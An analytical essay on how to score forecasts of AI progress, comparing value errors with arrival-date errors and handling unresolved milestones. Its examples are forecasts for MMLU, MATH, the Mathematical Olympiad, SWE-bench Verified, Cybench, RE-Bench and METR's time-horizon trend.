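This second miss on MMLU was a smaller value error than the first miss on MATH but a larger arrival-date error. It was 14 points against 38, or 0.88 against 1.94 in log-odds, which is less than half the size on either scale. The arrival-date error was larger because the forecasters expected the record to rise only from 67.5% to 72.5% in a year, or 0.24 in log-odds. At that pace, the record would have reached GPT-4's score in early 2027, about four years after GPT-4 did, compared with an error of 2.9 years for MATH. The four years are only a rough figure, since they come from extending a one-year forecast well past its target date.

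### A gold medal at the Olympiad

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields the questions covered, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting other events. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then forecast again.

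Minerva came out around the time the first forecasts were due. Steinhardt reports that the superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had just achieved. They raised their forecasts in the later stage. The AI experts' forecasts were higher from the start, perhaps only because more of them had heard about Minerva in time.

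For one question, forecasters estimated the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. The median answer was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among domain experts. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Olympiad is held every July, so the errors are in whole years, +10 for the superforecasters and +5 for the experts.

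The medal forecasts have no value error. A medal is either won or not, so the error in a wrong forecast of "not yet" has no size. A yes-or-no milestone has a value error only if it is based on a continuous quantity that somebody has forecast.

The Olympiad gives forecasters a measurable quantity, a score out of 42 from six problems worth seven points each. The organisers set the score needed for gold after each contest. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, working with a second system for geometry, scored 28, one point short of gold. Because of this near miss, the baseline was already high when Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* previewed the 2025 contest, although no AI had yet reached gold. Google's Gemini Deep Think then scored 35, exactly the gold threshold that year. It failed the sixth problem, as did the other AI systems that reached gold. According to *Hurtling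 through 2026* (2026), several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the 2026 contest in Shanghai.

These scores rise by seven points a year, so a shortfall of one point in 2024 was equal to about seven weeks of progress, but it delayed the milestone by twelve months because the next contest was a year away. The conversion is rough because the problems are new each year and vary in difficulty, as the rise in the gold threshold from 29 to 35 suggests.

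For the superforecasters, we have only the date and the probability they gave to it, because nobody in the tournament was asked to forecast a score in points. If they had forecast, say, 14 points for 2025, they would have been 21 points too low, and we could compare that error with their errors on MATH.

### Milestones that haven't arrived

Milestones that arrive earlier than forecast can be scored first, while the scorer can't yet know the error for a milestone that hasn't been reached. The errors of ten years and three years therefore don't show that forecasters always predict dates that are too late.

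Forecasters in the tournament also erred in the other direction, overestimating progress in some technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), its latest scoring of the tournament, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, but the actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes, five doublings below the forecast.

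All of these have a value error. None yet had an arrival-date error in 2024, because neither the price of $4.50 nor the 0.32 million tonnes had been reached. An average of the tournament's arrival-date errors that year would therefore have included the Olympiad but left out hydrogen and carbon capture.

To see how large the bias can be, suppose forecasters predict the dates of six milestones, three of them exactly two years too late and three exactly two years too early. Their average error is zero. All dates fall on 1 January, and the forecasts are scored on 1 January 2026.

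| Milestone | Forecast date | Actual date | True error in years | What the scorer knows in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 2021 | +2 | +2 |
| B | 2023 | 2025 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 2025 | 2023 | +2 | +2 |
| D | 2025 | 2027 | −2 | at least one year too early |
| E | 2027 | 2025 | +2 | +2 |
| F | 2027 | 2029 | −2 | nothing yet |

Four milestones, A, B, C and E, have arrived, and their average error is +1 year. This makes the forecasters look a year too slow, although they had no bias. Much of this apparent bias arises because the average includes E but not F. Both were forecast for 2027, which is still in the future, so if either has already arrived, its forecast must have been too late. F's forecast was too early and would offset E's error, but F won't enter the average until 2029.

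The superforecasters' answer of 2035 is a forecast like E. In 2025 it could only prove too late or remain unresolved. It was ten years too late, but averaging that error with others would not give the typical bias of superforecasters.

Surveys of AI researchers have the same gap. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists milestones from a 2022 survey with the year by which researchers gave each one a 50% chance of happening, and marks those that had not happened. One of these was an AI decoding an unknown language with the help of something like the Rosetta Stone. It had no arrival date to compare with the median forecast of 2032, so a table of errors would have to leave its row blank.

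A tally of public predictions with deadlines can go wrong in a similar way. As of August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of its 12 predictions, one as a hit and four as misses, and left the other seven out of its hit rate. A prediction that something will happen by 2029 can become a hit in any year before then, but it usually can't become a miss until 2029, so nearly all predictions that settle before their deadlines will be hits.

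### How to score them anyway

The simplest remedy is to count the minimum error for a milestone that is overdue. D was due on 1 January 2025 and had not arrived a year later, so its forecast was at least one year too early, and the scorer can enter −1. The average is still +0.6 with D included, because E is counted and F isn't, so the scorer also has to choose milestones by their forecast date and not by whether they have arrived. Only A, B, C and D were due by 2026. Their errors are +2, −2, +2 and at least −1 so far, which average +0.25. By 2027, when D arrives, the average is zero.

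The drawback is the wait. Under this rule, the superforecasters' error on the Olympiad can't enter an average until 2035.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred, with superforecasters further off than AI experts, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress. Things the company heads expected in six months took six to 18 months. The upper end of that range would be too low if Todd left out predictions that had not yet come true, because 18 months of data can't include longer delays.

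A scorer who doesn't want to wait for a milestone to arrive can instead score the probability that a forecaster gave to its arriving by a given day. This can be done on that day whether or not the milestone has arrived. The superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% to an AI winning Olympiad gold by July 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. One common score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, where lower is better. Because an AI did win, the superforecasters score 3.8 and the experts 2.5. If no AI had won, the superforecasters would have done slightly better, scoring 0.02 to the experts' 0.09.

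The scorer still has to choose the evaluation date in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, which covered the Olympiad, MATH, MMLU and a reading-comprehension benchmark called QuALITY. The average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for domain experts. But the Olympiad question asked for the year in which an AI would win, so it could resolve by 2025 only if an AI had won. If none had, the 97.7% probability that superforecasters gave to that outcome would not have entered the average. Without the Olympiad question, the averages are 12.2% and 30.0%. Both groups still underestimated AI, and superforecasters still did so by more, but the gap between forecast and outcome is slightly smaller.

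Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual forecaster, but neither the median nor the individuals in either group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

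Survival analysis, the branch of statistics behind Lee and Whitmore's formula for patients who never relapse, combines the two approaches. Medical researchers constantly face patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they use the fact that each one has survived *at least* so long. Applied to a forecast that gives a probability for every year, the score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} -\ln P(\text{arrival in the actual year}) & \text{if the milestone has arrived,} \\ -\ln P(\text{arrival after today}) & \text{if it has not.} \end{cases}$$

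A forecaster's score thus gets worse the longer a milestone remains unresolved. The solar forecast in the previous section gave a 50% chance that the price would reach its target within 10 years and a 90% chance within 17.5. If the price still hadn't reached it after 10 years, the score would be 0.69, and after 17.5 years it would be 2.3. A forecaster who had allowed for a longer wait would have a better score.

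This score uses every milestone from the start, including F, and doesn't favour late forecasts over early ones, but it needs a probability for each year. Someone who has only extended a line through past data to get a date would first have to say how uncertain the line is, for instance with a random walk like Farmer and Lafond's. If a forecast gives only a date, the minimum error is the best a scorer can do.

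## Forecasts for three AI agent benchmarks

In February 2025 Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published forecasts that we can score both ways without extending anyone's line past its last point. They predicted the scores that AI agents would have at the start of 2026 and also the month in which agents would reach a chosen high score. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The forecasts cover three benchmarks:

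- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and the agent has to fix the bug.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- RE-Bench, made by METR, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A score of 0 is the performance of the code the agent starts with, and 1 is the level that human experts set.

### Six ways to draw the line

Pimpale and colleagues first compared six forecasting methods. Each method starts from one of two inputs, a model's release date or the logarithm of the amount of computation that went into training it. The simplest methods go straight from the input $x$ to the benchmark score $y$ with an S-shaped curve, which is a straight line in log-odds:

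$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = ax + b.$$

The other four methods take two steps. They predict a general measure of capability from the input with a straight line, $z = cx + d$, and then predict the score from that measure with an S-shaped curve. One such measure is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and pick the better one. The other is PC-1, the first principal component of a table of benchmark results, which is the single number per model that captures the most variation in its scores. Putting the two steps together gives

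$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = ecx + (ed + f),$$

where $e$ and $f$ are the slope and intercept of the second step.

If $x$ is the release date, all these forecasts are straight lines in log-odds against time, and they differ only in how they estimate the line. The one-step method estimates its slope from the few models that were at the frontier when they were released. The two-step methods also use frontier models to estimate $c$, but they estimate $e$ from every model, assuming that weaker models follow the same relation between general capability and score. Because the forecasts are straight lines, value errors in log-odds convert exactly to errors in time.

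The backtest used 38 models with results on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. Using an expanding window, they fitted each method to the first group, then the first two, then the first three, each time testing it on the next group. They counted errors only for models at the frontier. The table shows the root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses. A value of 0.082 means a typical miss of about 8 percentage points.

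| Intermediate step | From release date | From training computation |
|---|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |
| Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| None | 0.125 | 0.119 |

All six figures are value errors. The paper has no arrival-date errors for the backtest, and we can't calculate them without the slope of each fitted line. Some test windows were as short as two months, which is short enough for a method to do well by getting the current level right even if its slope is poor. The arrival date of a distant milestone depends heavily on the slope. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer lead times, and that the small number of frontier models makes the errors noisy. The gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is therefore weak evidence that PC-1 is better than Elo.

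The forecasts used the second-best method, which predicts Elo from date and then benchmark score from Elo. Almost every leading model had an Elo rating, but many lacked the benchmark results that PC-1 needs.

### The forecasts

An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it. Pimpale and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with it, while the best public agent using the same model solved 62.2%. They therefore made one forecast for simple agents and another for well-tuned agents, basing the second on the best publicly reported scores.

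| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Milestone | Forecast date | 95% interval for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The first two rows are for well-tuned agents. RE-Bench had no public results from well-tuned agents, so its forecast uses METR's scores for eight models, and METR had put little effort into tuning its agents. The intervals come from refitting the lines to 10,000 random resamples of the data. They extend further on the late side, as the arrival times for solar prices did.

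Nearly all the data came from models that had improved mainly through larger training runs. The method did not account for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative.

### Scoring both the values and the dates

The best model on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9%, averaged over five trials, in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The card also lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 77.9%. The companies used different agents, but the forecast was for the best publicly reported score and was based on data that also mixed agents.

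The record then barely moved for months. *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of dated scores from There's AI For That, has Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% on 5 February 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6% two weeks later. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had an average single-attempt success rate of 82% on 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 became the first Anthropic model to score above 90%.

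The date when a model first passed 1 on RE-Bench is less certain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives Gemini 3 Pro's 1.13 as the best score at the end of 2025. Google released that model in November, but an earlier model might already have passed 1, so we know only the latest possible arrival date.

We calculated the errors in the table from the published figures, counting each forecast month from its first day. For RE-Bench, we computed log-odds with 1.67 as the highest possible score, as Pimpale and colleagues did.

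| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score, start of 2026 | 80.9% | 82% | 1.13 |
| Value error | +6 points | −16 points | −0.40 |
| Value error in log-odds | +0.46 | −0.85 | −0.99 |
| Time-equivalent error | 3 months too early | 6 months too late | 17 months too late |
| Milestone | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Actual arrival | April 2026 | February 2026 | not known, November 2025 at the latest |
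| Arrival-date error | 1 month too early | 10 months too late | at least 12 months too late |

SWE-bench has the smallest error on every measure. The Cybench and RE-Bench errors are similar in log-odds, but the RE-Bench error corresponds to almost three times as much time because its forecast line was less than half as steep.

Scores on Cybench reached 90% two months before the forecast's 95% interval began. The forecast for RE-Bench had a larger error, but its interval was nearly eight years wide and easily included November 2025.

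### The SWE-bench error in months

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast line rose from 87% in January 2026 to 90% in March. In log-odds, that is a rise from 1.90 to 2.20, or about 0.15 a month. The actual score was 80.9%, or 1.44 in log-odds, which is 0.46 below the January forecast. At 0.15 a month, the forecast was about three months early.

In raw percentages, the miss would have been four months, because the forecast line rose by only 1.5 points a month between January and March. A line that is straight in log-odds flattens as it approaches 100%, so using this later slope makes the miss look longer than it was. The line had taken about three months to climb the six points before January, or two points a month.

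The arrival-date error at 90% was only about one month. Flattening doesn't explain this second difference, because the log-odds scale already allows for flattening. If the actual frontier had risen from 80.9% in January at the forecast's pace, it would have reached 90% at the end of May, three months late. Instead it stayed at 80.9% until April and then rose 13 points in a day.

Flattening does explain why that jump made up so much time. On the forecast line, going from 80.9% to 93.9% takes more than eight months, while a 13-point rise from 50% takes three and a half. A commenter on LessWrong's page for the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* estimated that the scores of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview corresponded to time horizons of 6 and 34 hours, a difference of two and a half doublings. At METR's 131-day pace, that would be about 11 months of progress.

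The jump also reversed the sign of the value error. On 6 April the forecast line was at about 91.5%, more than 10 points above the record, and on 7 April it was 2.4 points below the new record.

The date also depends on which models count. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could use, scored 87.6% on 16 April. By 1 September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% and two models from other developers above 96%. If the milestone requires a generally available model, it arrived between mid-April and September, and the forecast was six weeks to six months too early.

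The three-month figure is rough because it depends on a slope taken from two points close together. Pimpale and colleagues point out that their median dates needn't lie on the line that gives their January scores. Their introduction also gives 85% for the start of 2026, but the abstract and results give 87%. Using 85% would shrink the miss and steepen the slope, reducing the error to about five weeks. Taking the slope over a longer period gives a larger error. If the line passed through the 62.2% that the best agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached by the end of 2024, its slope was about 0.11 a month and the miss was equivalent to four months.

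Other forecasters also expected faster progress on this benchmark. The median forecast in a 2025 survey was 88% for the end of the year, and the scenario *AI 2027* forecast 85% by mid-2025. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores had stopped near 80%. It estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems contain errors, and all the models in its own tests had together solved only 87% of the problems. If the highest achievable score had been 88%, the forecast of 87% would still have had a value error of six points, but the arrival-date error for 90% would have been infinite because no model could ever have reached it. The later scores rule out a ceiling that low, though they may partly reflect memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its material has entered the models'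 training data. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, before any model had reached 90%.

### Regraded results on Cybench

For Cybench, the time-equivalent error is six months and the arrival-date error is ten months. Grading mistakes may account for much of the difference. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it had marked some successful attempts as failures, and that its new figures might not match the old ones. On the 35 tasks it now used, Opus 4.5 scored 89% instead of 82%, and Opus 4.6 scored 100%.

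With an actual score of 89%, the value error grows from −16 points to −23, and the time-equivalent error grows from six months to ten, which equals the arrival-date error. The smaller set of tasks may also have contributed, since Anthropic left out four or five tasks for technical reasons and those could have been unusually hard.

The regraded score also leaves Opus 4.5 one point short of the 90% milestone. Each of the 35 tasks is worth almost three points, so if Opus 4.5 had reliably solved one more, the milestone's arrival would have moved from February 2026 to November 2025 and the date error would have increased from ten months to twelve.

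A scorer who relied on a public leaderboard could have reached the opposite conclusion. TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense* page, which tracks such benchmarks, had not been updated for six months and still listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the best model on Cybench, with 55%. Against that score, the forecast of 66% looks 11 points too high, or about three months too early. Developers' own results are a better guide to the frontier here, but the developers chose the agents and task sets.

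### Different conditions on RE-Bench

The RE-Bench errors are the largest in the table and the least reliable. Pimpale and colleagues didn't know the details of the agent METR used for their data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that need internet access. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and Google took the best result on four of them. Google used the average on the fifth because the agent couldn't see its score and so couldn't have picked its best attempt.

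Taking the best of 16 attempts raises a score, so part of the gap between 0.73 and 1.13 could come from the test conditions. But 1.13 may also be too low. Epoch AI notes that Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have done better than Gemini 3 Pro if tested the same way.

METR's own runs support this for Opus 4.5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists them as success rates, which can be compared between models but not with scores like 1.13. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each succeeded 35% of the time, and Opus 4.5 succeeded 62% of the time. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models when Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast, had a rate of 9%. Progress was clearly fast, and the forecast was probably well over half a year too late, but the 17-month error in the table is much less certain than the errors for SWE-bench.

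### The forecast for simple agents

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that simple agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028. The closest comparison is a leaderboard that gives every model only a command line and a basic loop for using it. The programmer Simon Willison notes that every model gets the same system prompt, so differences in tuning don't affect the ranking. Opus 4.5 led the leaderboard in February 2026 with 76.8%, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026).

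This forecast was 23 points too low, or 1.04 in log-odds. Its line rose by 0.085 a month, about half as fast as the line for well-tuned agents, so the miss equaled about a year of progress at the forecast rate. The date error was larger, at least 16 months. The forecast put 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI reported 97% in September 2026, also with a simple agent that it used for several models.

The two SWE-bench forecasts missed in opposite directions because tuning came to matter much less. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public agent had scored 29 points higher than the simple one. The forecasts implied a gap of 33 points in January 2026, but the gap for Opus 4.5 was about 4. This may be partly because newer models reason at length by themselves. The leaderboard ran Opus 4.5 with a high level of reasoning, while the forecast for simple agents assumed no such extra computation.

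## METR's time-horizon trend

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so its trend is of little use for forecasting several years ahead. METR's time horizon has no maximum, and many forecasts of AI timelines extrapolate its trend. METR has also defended its dates by converting a value error into a date error. It argues that the trend is so steep that even a tenfold error in the measurements would move the dates by only about two years.

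### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes to do the task, and models usually finish several times faster. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated the horizons of 12 frontier models released from 2019 to 2025.

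They assembled 170 tasks, ranging from picking out the right file in a few seconds to software projects of many hours. Skilled programmers and other specialists attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of each task. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its record:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

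Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the length of the task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. It was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

A model with a two-hour time horizon can have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

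Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of $h$ against release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They estimated the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a line. Nguyen and Fithian criticize the scale in their reanalysis but do not dispute the exponential growth.

### A tenfold error in months

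If every true horizon is a tenth of the measured one, the trend reaches any given horizon $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, doublings later. At seven months per doubling, the delay is about 23 months, close to METR's figure of two years. At the faster pace since 2023, 131 days per doubling, it is about 14 months.

The same arithmetic applies to some real doubts about METR's scale. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons are four to six times shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. They also found that contractors, whose times set the task lengths, took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to fix its software. In a later note on the measure's limitations, METR says horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen. But ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts lengthens horizons by 28 to 47%.

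| Change to the measure | Factor | Shift in dates at 207 days per doubling | Shift at 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% | 4 to 6 | 14 to 18 months later | 9 to 11 months later |
| Maintainers' times instead of contractors' | 5 to 18 | 16 to 28 months later | 10 to 18 months later |
| Visual computer use instead of software | 40 to 100 | 36 to 45 months later | 23 to 29 months later |
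| Counting failed human attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 | 2 to 4 months earlier | 1.5 to 2.5 months earlier |

These conversions assume that the factor stays the same as models improve. That looks right for the 80% horizon, because its doubling time was 204 days, almost the same as for the 50% horizon. METR reports similar exponential trends, at different levels, for other kinds of work.

### Errors of level and errors of slope

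A constant-factor error shifts the level of the whole line, so every milestone arrives early or late by the same number of months, however distant it is.

An error of slope grows with distance. If the forecast has a doubling time of $d_F$, the actual doubling time is $d_A$, and a milestone is $n$ doublings above the starting level, then

$$D = n(d_F - d_A).$$

With 207 days forecast and 131 days actual, the forecast loses 76 days on every doubling. It is two and a half months late for a milestone one doubling away, and more than two years late for one ten doublings away. (A forecaster who draws a straight line when the true curve bends upward has the same problem, only worse.)

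METR is more confident in the slope of its trend than in the horizon levels. If its tasks are easy for AI, all models' horizons rise together and the slope stays the same. But an error that depends on task length changes the slope. Kwa and colleagues probably saw this when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code, and compared with contractors' times they were too low, especially for the easiest tasks. That shortens the horizons of weak models and makes progress look faster. The doubling time was about 70 days, against 143 on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

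A similar problem could affect METR's main trend. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its current set that take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which outsiders can't test without more data. METR's two-year argument does not cover a tenfold error that affects long tasks but not short ones.

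### From o3 to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of full-time work, as their milestone. They reasoned that new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a person does.

Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of 91, or 6.5 doublings. Counting from o3's release, that takes 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling, which gives December 2028, or 2.3 years at 131 days per doubling, which gives August 2027. The 16-month gap comes entirely from the difference in doubling time.

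The central date in METR's own sensitivity analysis, mid-2029, is later than either. Kwa and colleagues got it by extending the fitted line, and o3 was above that line. Working backwards from mid-2029 at 207 days per doubling puts the line at roughly one hour in April 2025, so o3 was almost a doubling, or about six months, ahead of the trend. Choosing the wrong starting point, whether the latest model or the line, is an error of level, and here it shifts the forecast arrival date by about six months.

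For the sensitivity analysis, Kwa and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks, runs and models, added noise to the human times and varied the settings of the fit. Their 80% interval for the milestone runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end. The interval is narrow because almost none of these variations produced a doubling time much longer than eight months. It leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between the tasks and real work, which they say are the source of most of their uncertainty. If the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, they expected the milestone as early as 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in a trend fitted to seven models.

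### The March 2025 trend against later models

METR first published the trend in March 2025, when the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes. The forecast in the table starts at 60 minutes and doubles every seven months. The table compares this forecast with METR's measurements of later models on the same tasks, and the last column gives the arrival-date error for the horizon each model reached.

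| Model | Release | Forecast horizon | Measured horizon | Forecast too low by | Forecast too late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | factor of 2.1 | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | factor of 2.2 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12.0 hours | factor of 3.9 | 14 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.8 hours | at least 16 hours | factor of 4.3 or more | 15 months or more |

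The first two readings are slightly too high relative to the others. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 25%, equivalent to about two months of growth at the forecast pace.

The errors roughly double between August 2025 and April 2026. They would have stayed constant if only the trend's level had been wrong, so the main fault was in the slope. The delay is shorter if the forecast value is used as the milestone instead. The trend predicted a horizon of 3.1 hours for February 2026, but GPT-5 had already passed that in August 2025, so the forecast was six months late rather than 14.

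People who knew the trend well were also too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a leading horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours and that she raised her estimate in case progress had accelerated. Three weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative.

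### The 16-hour ceiling

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR regards any reading above 16 hours on the 1.1 tasks as unreliable. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so when a model solves most of the long ones, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the tasks as nearly saturated.

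The interval for Mythos Preview is also wide when measured in months. The March 2025 trend would have been about eight months late if the model's time horizon is 8.5 hours, and more than two years late if it is 55 hours.

Opus 4.6 was below the ceiling, but its interval still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how fragile such an estimate is. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on the public RE-Bench tasks. In another test, METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The horizon fell to nine hours even though the model's record had improved, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks.

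These changes affect the verdict on the forecast less than they seem to. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, the March 2025 trend predicted that horizon eight or nine months too late. Even if the horizon is 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, the prediction was more than five months late.

METR raised its measurement ceiling in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the frontier reached Cotra's 80th percentile, the top of her range. The March 2025 trend would have reached 40 hours in spring 2028, at least 16 months too late, though this comparison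 mixes two sets of tasks.

The one-month milestone is another 2.1 doublings from 40 hours. Counting from November 2026, those doublings would take until mid-2027 if each took 3.6 months, or until early 2028 if each took seven months. The central forecast of mid-2029 is therefore on course to be one and a half to two years too late, but the milestone remains unresolved.

### How Time Horizon 1.1 stretched the scale

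For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed, rising from 56 minutes to 60. Weaker models' horizons fell, with two versions of GPT-4 dropping by 35% and 57%, while most stronger models' horizons rose, GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models compared were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

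Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used the seven models with readings on both versions to link them:

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + 1.206\,\log_2 h_{\text{old}}.$$

If the coefficient were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor. Because it is 1.206, a gap of one doubling on the old tasks becomes about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's 131.

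Seven models are too few to estimate the size of the stretch precisely. Costa's 95% interval is 1.021 to 1.390, and removing one model at a time gives estimates from 1.126 to 1.275. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models. The readings METR published in January, before its March correction, give a coefficient of about 1.26.

Like any change of scale, a stretch changes the value error but not the date error, as long as the scorer also converts the forecast. A doubling every seven months on the old tasks becomes a doubling every 5.8 months on the new scale. This conversion raises the forecast for Opus 4.6 from 3.1 hours to 3.9. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 3.1 instead of 3.9, and too late by nine months instead of 14. About a third of the delay in the table may therefore come from the new tasks rather than from faster progress.

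METR tested Opus 4.5 on both versions, however, and its horizon rose by only 11%, much less than the link implies. On the old tasks alone, a forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes was too low by a factor of 2.1, and its arrival date was between seven and eight months too late. Both errors are almost the same as those in the table.

METR's own long-run figure doesn't resolve this. The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days on both versions, but METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. It carried over their old values, so the newer trend line combines two scales.

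For a milestone fixed in hours, the forecast date does depend on the version of METR's tasks. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at each version's doubling time since 2023 puts a 167-hour horizon in July 2028 with the old tasks and in October 2027, nine months earlier, with the new ones.

### Time horizons and real work

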